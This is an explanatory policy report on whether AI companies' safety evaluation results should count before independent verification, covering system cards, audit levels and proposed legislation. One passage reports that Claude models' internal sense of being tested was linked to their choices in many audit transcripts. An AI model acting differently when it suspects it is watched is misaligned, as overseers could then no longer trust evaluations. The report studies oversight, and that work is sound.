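# Should AI safety test results count before an independent body has verified them?

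## What an AI evaluation result is and what it means to verify one

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The companies that build the most capable models run evaluations before each release. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others test for failures, such as a model claiming to have finished work it never did. The companies publish the results, usually in a long document called a system card. The company that built the model picks the tests, runs most of them and writes the conclusions.

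Regulators, customers and the public use these results, but people disagree about whether a result should count before a verifier, meaning a body outside the company, has checked it. Checking takes time, and new models arrive quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published system cards for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. The words "result", "check" and "count" each have several meanings, and the disagreement is hard to follow without separating those meanings.

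### One result, from the model to the published sentence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which human experts averaged 0.221. The test consists of multiple-choice questions, some with images, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic concluded that this and other scores supported the view that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold". CB-1 is its label for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic took several steps to get from the model to that conclusion, and readers have to take its word for something at each step.

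The first thing to check is which version of the model was tested. A company saves many copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. It also makes "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a biology question gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's card says that all the evaluations in that section were run on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A couple of pages later, it says that several scores on the automated CB-1 tests, the group that includes VCT, came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The more specific statement is probably right, but a reader can't tell from the two statements which snapshot produced the VCT score of 0.58.

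A result also depends on how the test is implemented. Anthropic had recently updated its implementation of VCT so that newer models could use their settings for thinking and effort. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old implementation and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so the two models swapped places. Anthropic says these differences don't matter for CB-1, which is plausible given that experts average 0.221, but a reader can learn almost nothing from a gap of three or four hundredths between two models on this test.

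The reader also has to trust that the model did not train on the questions. A company can get this wrong without anybody lying. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company first wrote that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. It then corrected itself: the training data had included the public test set as well. (The reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set, so they stood.)

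A result also depends on the prompt, tools, time and number of attempts that testers give the model. For VCT, Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards for these details. It is more explicit about a task in which the model designs RNA sequences, where it allowed two hours of tool use, a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and eight attempts. In a second version, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every metric. Companies sometimes misstate these conditions by accident. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

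Scoring looks simple for multiple-choice questions, since the VCT score is the mean over all trials. On other tests, the result can depend on the scoring rule. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, reports tests of Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards. Vals AI let older Claude models step in when Fable refused, and they helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on a benchmark called SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% with those tasks scored normally and 10.69% with all of them marked as failures. Either rule is defensible, but a reader needs to know which one the tester used.

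Anthropic then considers two thresholds, one numerical and one described in words. It calls a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times that. The other threshold is CB-1, and no VCT score automatically puts a model over it. OpenAI also defines its "Critical" level of hacking ability in words. One of the two ways to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Someone at the company has to judge whether a set of scores meets that description. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November card, agreed with the company that the new model had not crossed the next biology threshold, CB-2. But it asked what kind of higher number would have triggered it.

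The last part of a result is the sentence that states the finding. Anthropic states its CB-1 finding with three levels of confidence in the same card. In the summary, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". In the findings, it writes that it is difficult to say so with full confidence. After the test results, it writes that the capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The difference has little effect here, because Anthropic treats the model as over the threshold and applies the matching safeguards. The wording would matter far more for a model just below a threshold that its developer would rather not cross.

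At every step, a reader still cannot see whether the company reported selectively, leaving out tests because of their results, or whether the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures on the second problem. In 35% of the transcripts from its automated behavioral audit of Mythos 5.1, and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the company's investigators linked the model's internal sense of being in a test to a concrete choice it made. Those figures concern conduct, and results on a virology quiz may be less affected.

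### Four kinds of check

Five things can be wrong with a reported result. Someone may have forged the document. The company may have fabricated the number, reported selectively, or made an honest error. The test may also be too weak for even an accurate score to be good evidence of how dangerous the AI is. Verifiers can use four kinds of check, each of which addresses a different part of this list.

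A provenance check takes the least effort. The verifier confirms that the document comes from the body it names, but not that its contents are true, so forgery is the only problem on the list that this check exposes. For the 0.58, the verifier confirms that the file came from Anthropic and is the current version, since developers revise their cards after publication. OpenAI (2026), for instance, added results from updated alignment evaluations to its GPT-6 Astra card that September.

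In a record check, the verifier examines the logs, methods and data behind the number. For the virology score, the verifier would check the transcript of each trial, the answer key, which snapshot was tested and any runs missing from the card. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two forms of record check. In a methodology review, assessors ask whether a test measures what its users claim it does, for example whether a hacking exercise tests real attacks or only puzzle-solving. In a holistic review, they trace the argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion and look for weak inferences.

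OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an external review of a safety test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that test, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review it instead. Over several weeks, it shared evaluation outputs and details of the method with them. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

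Record checks vary a lot in depth. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also for METR, was based on the company's internal report alone and is, in its own words, "relatively lightweight". Outsiders with no special access can do only a limited check from public evidence, as MCNAIR did when it reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1.

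A verifier with the records can find errors that repeating the test would not reveal, such as the one about ARC-AGI-1 training data. The verifier can also find selective reporting if the company hands over its unpublished runs, and fabrication unless the company fabricated the logs too. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that reviewers of methodology cannot catch faults that emerge only when somebody runs the test.

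The public also cannot repeat a record check for itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of that assessment still have to rely on trust, but they are trusting METR instead of Anthropic, which may well be an improvement.

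A re-run repeats the developer's own test on the same model to see whether the result recurs. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication testing and notes that assessors usually pick results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. To repeat the test, they need a near-identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rubric. A tester who buys access to the public product may not get the right model. For example, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's filters screened each prompt to Fable 5 for biology and cybersecurity, among other subjects, and either refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

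Model outputs also vary from run to run, so a score of 0.56 on a re-run of VCT would support the reported 0.58. A score of 0.30 would suggest fabrication or a serious mistake. Neither score would help a verifier decide whether VCT is a good measure of danger or whether Anthropic had left out other tests.

In an independent test, the verifier designs the test and runs it. The Frontier Model Forum includes in this category open-ended assessment, where outsiders choose their own methods, and adversarial testing, where they try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Independent testing is the best remedy for a weak test, though the verifier's own test can be weak too. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks ready.

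Independent testers still rely on the developer for information. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a few tasks, including one on open-ended research. It based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading.

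| Check | Forgery | Fabrication | Selective reporting | Honest error | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Record check | Finds it, if the records come straight from the developer | Finds it, unless the logs are false too | Finds it only with access to unpublished runs | Finds errors in the records and the write-up | Often finds it |
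| Re-run | Finds it only if the forged score fails to recur | Finds large inventions | Misses it | Finds errors in running and scoring | Misses it |
| Independent test | Misses it | Finds it only indirectly | May uncover a hidden ability, but not the hidden result | Finds it only indirectly | Finds it, if the new test is better |

Checks lower in the table cost more and generally provide stronger evidence, but they don't include the cheaper checks above them. A verifier could run an excellent independent test of Mythos 5.1 on biology and never notice that Anthropic had copied the VCT score incorrectly.

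The Frontier Model Forum sorts all this work into three categories by purpose. Confirmation includes methodology review, holistic review and replication, so it covers both record checks and re-runs. Robustness corresponds to independent tests. Supplementation covers outside experts who help a developer with its own assessment, for example by designing a biology test the company lacks the staff to build. This help can improve a result but does not verify it, so a reader who sees an outside organization's name in a system card needs to know which kind of work it did.

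"Evaluation", "verification" and "audit" also differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a system or of the organization behind it. This report keeps the narrower sense of a test of a model. The paper defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's records, technology and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit may or may not include testing a model, and the paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits. An outside evaluation therefore does not necessarily verify any claim. METR (2026), for example, collected evidence on the research abilities of Claude Opus 5.5, but said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any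 threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### What it means for a result to count

A result can count as grounds for allowing a model's release. Developers' own policies tie release conditions to thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the company strengthened its protections against harmful hacking and tightened the isolation of its internal systems when it found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold. Anthropic likewise applies filters and access controls because of its CB-1 finding. Such decisions can go wrong through a false pass, which accepts a model that should have been stopped, or a false alarm, which stops one that should have been accepted.

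An AI evaluation result can count towards legal compliance. For example, Anthropic tests its models against the risk tiers in its compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

Buyers and insurers may rely on an evaluation result. A hospital or ministry choosing a model can rarely test it thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues argue that shared outside assessments would spare such customers much of that work and give insurers the data they need to price coverage. That data matters because some insurers now exclude harms from AI altogether.

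The public may also believe or doubt an evaluation result. After Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability, skeptics suspected exaggeration, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence to check the claim.

A result can count in one of these senses and not in another. An insurer may refuse to price a policy on the same score that the developer has already used to settle its release conditions. There are three broad positions on when a result should count, and a person can hold different ones for release, law, commerce and belief:

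- **Verify first:** a result counts only after a designated verifier has checked it and issued it again in its own name, a rule known as re-certification.
- **Rely on the developer:** a result counts when the developer publishes it, and the developer answers for its accuracy.
- **Accept now and audit later:** a result counts at once but provisionally, and it loses that standing if a later check goes against it.

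## The case for counting only independently verified results

Under a strict verify-first rule, Anthropic's score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 on the virology test would not count until an independent body re-certified it. Few people defend a rule that strict, but many more accept the premises behind it, which together make a serious argument.

### From a conflict of interest to a rule

A favorable safety result lets a company release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Safety teams therefore come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early to meet a launch date. This pressure can distort results even if nobody lies, because people in a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves and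 explain warnings away. The incentive exists whether developers' published results turn out to be mostly right or often wrong.

Outsiders also can't see what a developer left out. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scoring above a danger threshold on each run of a noisy test. A developer that runs the test four times has a 94% chance of getting at least one score below the threshold (1 − 0.5⁴). It could then publish only that score without saying anything false. Publishing everything would fix this, but some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust. They also expect public information to become less useful, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where no outsider can test them.

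Careful and careless reports also look alike to outsiders. One company might spend two months trying to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and another might spend an afternoon. Both can report that they found no evidence of danger, and the careless company is more likely to find none because weak tests find less. Economists call this adverse selection. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, sellers who pay for quality lose out to sellers who don't. Brundage and colleagues expect this in AI, since responsible developers have higher costs while less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply. Voluntary audits only partly help, because the companies that agree to one pay for it and their competitors don't. This is the best reason to make verification a general rule.

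The remaining premise is that a single issuer would make results easier to compare. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swapped places on the virology test when Anthropic changed its own implementation, so readers can learn very little from a small gap between two different companies' scores. A single issuer using one procedure would remove much of that problem. Auditors who work with several companies could also notice patterns that no single developer would see. But this supports a common procedure more than a single issuer. Several verifiers could follow the same protocol, and Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors so that the system still works if one of them fails.

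### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026. Fortune (2026) summed up its idea as not letting AI companies "grade their own homework". In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it aims to make outside audits of the most capable AI "effective and universal". According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, released with the launch, has 48 authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it.

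One definition of a frontier AI audit requires auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. For both, they need deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

The audit covers the whole company. A developer may control its flagship product well while staff use a riskier version internally, or while its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) sit on a poorly protected server. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discuss this shift from auditing models to auditing organizations in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Auditing the organization goes further than re-certification because a verifier could check every number in a system card and never learn about a model that the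 card leaves out.

Other industries offer both encouragement and warnings about independent verification. Companies will pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products if customers avoid uncertified goods, and financial auditors show that outsiders can review very sensitive records without leaking them. But the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX have been blamed partly on excessive self-certification, and Enron and Wirecard are cited as cases where auditors depended on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Finance also has an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less.

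To avoid the same misunderstanding in AI, the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should have in an audit's conclusions. The cost figures are the authors' rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
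| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; internal safety arguments; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to all models and training data; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
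| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but the auditor would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and would miss deliberate concealment. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and can catch cherry-picked results, so this is the lowest level that addresses omitted tests. They could still miss a sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 auditors should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for situations where even a small risk of cheating matters, such as verifying a US-China agreement on AI safety.

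The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That second group could include, for example, any company that had a system within three months of the best available at some point in the past year. The authors leave open who should meet the higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. A rule that results must be verified before they count, if meant to rule out deliberate fraud, would therefore have required a kind of audit that nobody could yet perform.

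The auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose wouldn't by itself delay a release. They want a deep review of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would cover whatever changes daily. A certification would lapse or drop to a lower level when the facts behind it changed. One of their sample AAL-2 findings is that the company followed its own release procedure, which leaves the decision to release with the company. The Decoder suggests that customers and insurers could require audits if governments don't. Brundage and colleagues are therefore close to the verify-first position on what outsiders should believe, but much less strict about when a company may release a model.

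### Proposals that would make release wait

Lawmakers and scholars have gone further, though some of their proposals are weaker than they look. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

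The bill's text sets no pass mark and doesn't state that testing must finish before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as prohibiting deployment until a model meets required safety criteria. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated could apparently release the model whatever the report contained.

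Announcing the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley (2025) complained that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including certification and licensing. The U.S. Senate bill was still a proposal when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected its text in February 2026.

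A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes much closer to requiring release to wait. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced AI systems would need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that development of advanced AI would pause until a new federal regulator had clear rules and processes for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the regulator would also get complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure and decide which systems count as advanced.

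*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives the bill's purpose as stopping companies "from building machines humans cannot control". Its backers' main concern is not whether system cards are reliable. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, with a Democratic majority incoming, Wilkins found that the bill was gaining support, but moderate Democrats had not committed to it.

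Legal scholars call this kind of rule "approval regulation." *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes it as requiring a company to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before regulators let it market a product. The paper considers requiring government approval to train a model, release its weights, or give customers access to it over the internet. Its precedents are the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. According to the paper, one advantage is that developers would have to make their safety case before development began.

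*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in oversight of large training runs. Companies would first notify the government of these runs, later submit risk assessments, and might eventually need prior approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Companies plan these runs at length and check them internally, so an outside review might fit into the schedule. But before training, the model doesn't exist, so the regulator would have no evaluation results to verify and would have to judge a forecast and a testing plan.

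Other American proposals would let the government stop a model without delaying every release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let officials block a release and let the company challenge them in federal court. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Anthropic's draft sets a higher bar. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could halt a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed verifiers would report on the largest developers at least every six months, but a release would not have to wait for a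 report.

Approval regulation keeps a model unreleased until the developer persuades the regulator, while a blocking power lets the developer release it unless the government acts in time. Even approval regulation is not the same as re-certification, because an agency could approve a model without reissuing any of the scores in its system card.

### Whether an unchecked result is worth nothing

A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a result, but it doesn't make an unchecked result worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is too dangerous to release, and that a biased developer passes 98% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10% to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.882), or about 4.3%. Even with a bias this severe, a pass cuts the chance by more than half. A pass would carry no information only if the developer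 passed dangerous models as often as safe ones.

A rule that counts only verified results is harder to defend when the results are unfavorable. When Anthropic reports that a model may significantly help people make biological weapons, it would be absurd to postpone safeguards until a verifier confirms the finding. Developers may also exaggerate such warnings, as skeptics suspected with Claude Mythos Preview, but a false alarm usually does less harm than ignoring a true one. A sensible verify-first rule would therefore apply only to results that favor the developer.

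The best reply on behalf of waiting accepts all of this and turns to harms that nobody can undo. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous despite its pass, *c* the share of dangerous models that a verifier would catch, and *H* the harm such a model would do that later withdrawal could neither prevent nor repair. Leaving aside the verifier's own false alarms, waiting is worth its cost *D* when

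*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*.

With *p* at 4.3% and a perfect verifier, *H* must be about 23 times the loss from waiting, *D*, for verification to be worth the delay. If a chatbot gives poor tax advice, the company can correct it the next week, so *H* is small. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model doesn't contain the virus, and *H* could be thousands of times *D*. The same report can therefore be credible enough to act on without verification in the first case but far too weak in the second.

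If an audit finds a problem after release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall them. A rule that release must wait for independent verification therefore makes the most sense for models with published weights. OpenAI took a voluntary step in that direction when it used outside reviewers before releasing gpt-oss.

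Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that aviation standards rose sharply after major crashes. They argue that avoiding the greatest risks from AI will take more foresight than that. They use the point to support audits, but it supports approval before release at least as well, since the drug law required such approval.

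This reply depends on the quality of the check. If the verifier catches only half of the dangerous models, *H* must be about 46 times the cost of waiting. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks and relies heavily on the company's statements, so its *c* may be low for the failures a developer would be most tempted to hide. A deeper audit would raise *c*, but it takes months, which also raises *D*. A rule about release also doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for instance, defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment would not stop a developer from using an untested model for its own research.

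## The case for relying on developers' own reports

People who would rely on developers' own reports argue that outside verifiers would add little or create new dangers, and that other pressures already keep developers honest enough for their published results to be useful. These arguments could hold even if developers have a stake in the results.

### Expertise and access

The people who built a model usually know best how to test it. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal work but can't replace it. Few organizations can do such assessments well, and some tests depend on trade secrets or on computing systems that a company can't safely share. A less skilled tester may also fail to draw out a dangerous ability, and the low score would falsely reassure people.

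OpenAI's adversarial retraining of gpt-oss, a model it released in August 2025, is a good test of this argument. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI played the attacker, assuming an expert with a computing budget of more than a million dollars. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. It did all of this with its own training system, which outsiders don't have.

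OpenAI had rated o3, an earlier model, below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI had outsiders review this work because few outsiders could have repeated it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers. METR (2025) reports that the transcripts it received came from a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had retrained in a similar way. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

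Even so, the review improved the experiment. A test called ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, was very important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also strengthened the simulated attack by training the biology version of the model on procedures with planted errors, and it added a new test based on unpublished procedures. It acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked urgent.

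The review could therefore establish that the experiment had a sensible design and that knowledgeable outsiders had helped fix gaps before the release. But the transcripts came from another model, so the reviewers couldn't confirm that OpenAI had run the experiment properly on gpt-oss itself. They also couldn't say whether OpenAI had chosen the right threshold for "High". When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was wise, and it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions stayed the same.

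The review also could not rule out a more capable attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little training data and used simple tools.

The best reply to the expertise argument is that OpenAI's reason for not repeating the work applies to the retraining, which was expensive, and much less to testing the retrained model. SecureBio tested the biology version and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio took to be the strongest open model at the time, and worse than o3. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do, partly because its own later tests showed that Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two open models released after SecureBio had finished, were about as capable. OpenAI may well have been right, but no outsider had tested this reassuring comparison. A developer's expertise is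 a much better reason to let it build the hardest experiments than to let nobody else examine the results.

### Security

Every organization with access to a model is another possible source of a leak. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but a small group got in on the day the company announced the restricted program in April 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the group guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's environment. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the guess drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. A verifier might need even more sensitive access, for example to a version of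 the model without safeguards.

But the contractor was a supplier, not a verifier, so Anthropic had already accepted this kind of risk to do business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each outside organization has an independent 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year. With ten suppliers, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.6%. Adding two verifiers raises it to about 11.4%. That increase matters, especially if the verifiers hold the most dangerous material, but it has to be weighed against what they might find.

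A developer can also give verifiers only the access a check requires. A record check on Anthropic's virology score, for instance, doesn't require the model's weights. OpenAI has already given some outside testers models with fewer safeguards, and let others read a model's reasoning, under security controls. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for consistent federal standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Security is a good reason to have fewer verifiers and stricter rules for them, but not to have none.

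### Penalties, reputation and whistleblowers

A developer that publishes a false result risks lawsuits, fines and the loss of customers' trust. Its employees may also report it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers. Unlike an outside review, these pressures don't delay a release. They can also expose facts that a reviewer would never see, because an employee may know about an unpublished test run and a court can order a company to hand over its records.

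Penalties deter only false statements that someone can detect, however. If a company would gain *G* from a false statement, faces a penalty *F* and has a chance *d* of getting caught, the penalty deters it only when

*d* × *F* > *G*.

The trade association NetChoice (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty for failing to comply with the Illinois audit requirement at $3 million. If a false safety report carried the same penalty and had a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost would be $300,000. That is the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of their lightest audit, and a major launch could be worth far more. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the loss, but only if the false report were exposed. Outside checks make exposure more likely, so they make penalties more effective.

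Selective reporting is even harder to punish, because it doesn't require a false statement. Whistleblowers can expose it if they know about the unpublished runs and will risk their careers to reveal them, but they're unlikely to expose a weak test when everyone at the company sincerely believes its result.

Liability for the harm itself would give developers a reason to run good tests as well as report them truthfully. But the law is unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that OpenAI's proposed federal framework states liability for severe harm only as a single principle and does not turn it into a usable standard. OpenAI also backed a state bill to limit liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Even strict liability would deter least where the potential harm is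 greatest, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

### Unsettled standards and the trade groups' objections

AI tests go out of date quickly. During the gpt-oss work alone, OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, updated an old virology test and dropped scores on high-school hacking puzzles from its model card because the puzzles had become too easy. If a law had named those tests a year earlier, companies might have had to keep using them. A central verifier could cause the same problem if it kept using a test after developers had found faults in it.

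The Business Software Alliance (2026), or BSA, made a similar argument against SB 813, a California bill to register independent verification organizations. It warned that the state could favor particular methods and benchmarks too early. It also objected that the bill set no minimum experience for verifiers, even though a state designation would make them more credible to customers and courts. Audits would be voluntary, but BSA expected companies to feel pressure to buy them as a defense because courts could consider them.

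The Business Software Alliance (BSA) prefers to leave standards to international bodies, and wants companies that use AI for high-risk purposes to assess the impact themselves. This comes closest to a legislative program for relying on developers. However, BSA's examples concern AI that makes important decisions about consumers, and a company's assessment of such a system wouldn't reveal whether a model can help someone build a weapon. In an earlier letter on California's AB 1405 bill, BSA (2025) said that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources.

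Other trade groups opposed the Illinois law, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked the governor to veto it because "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits. It wanted the state to study whether qualified auditors exist and what standards they would use, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. NetChoice wrote that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". It added that money spent on compliance could not go to research, including safety research.

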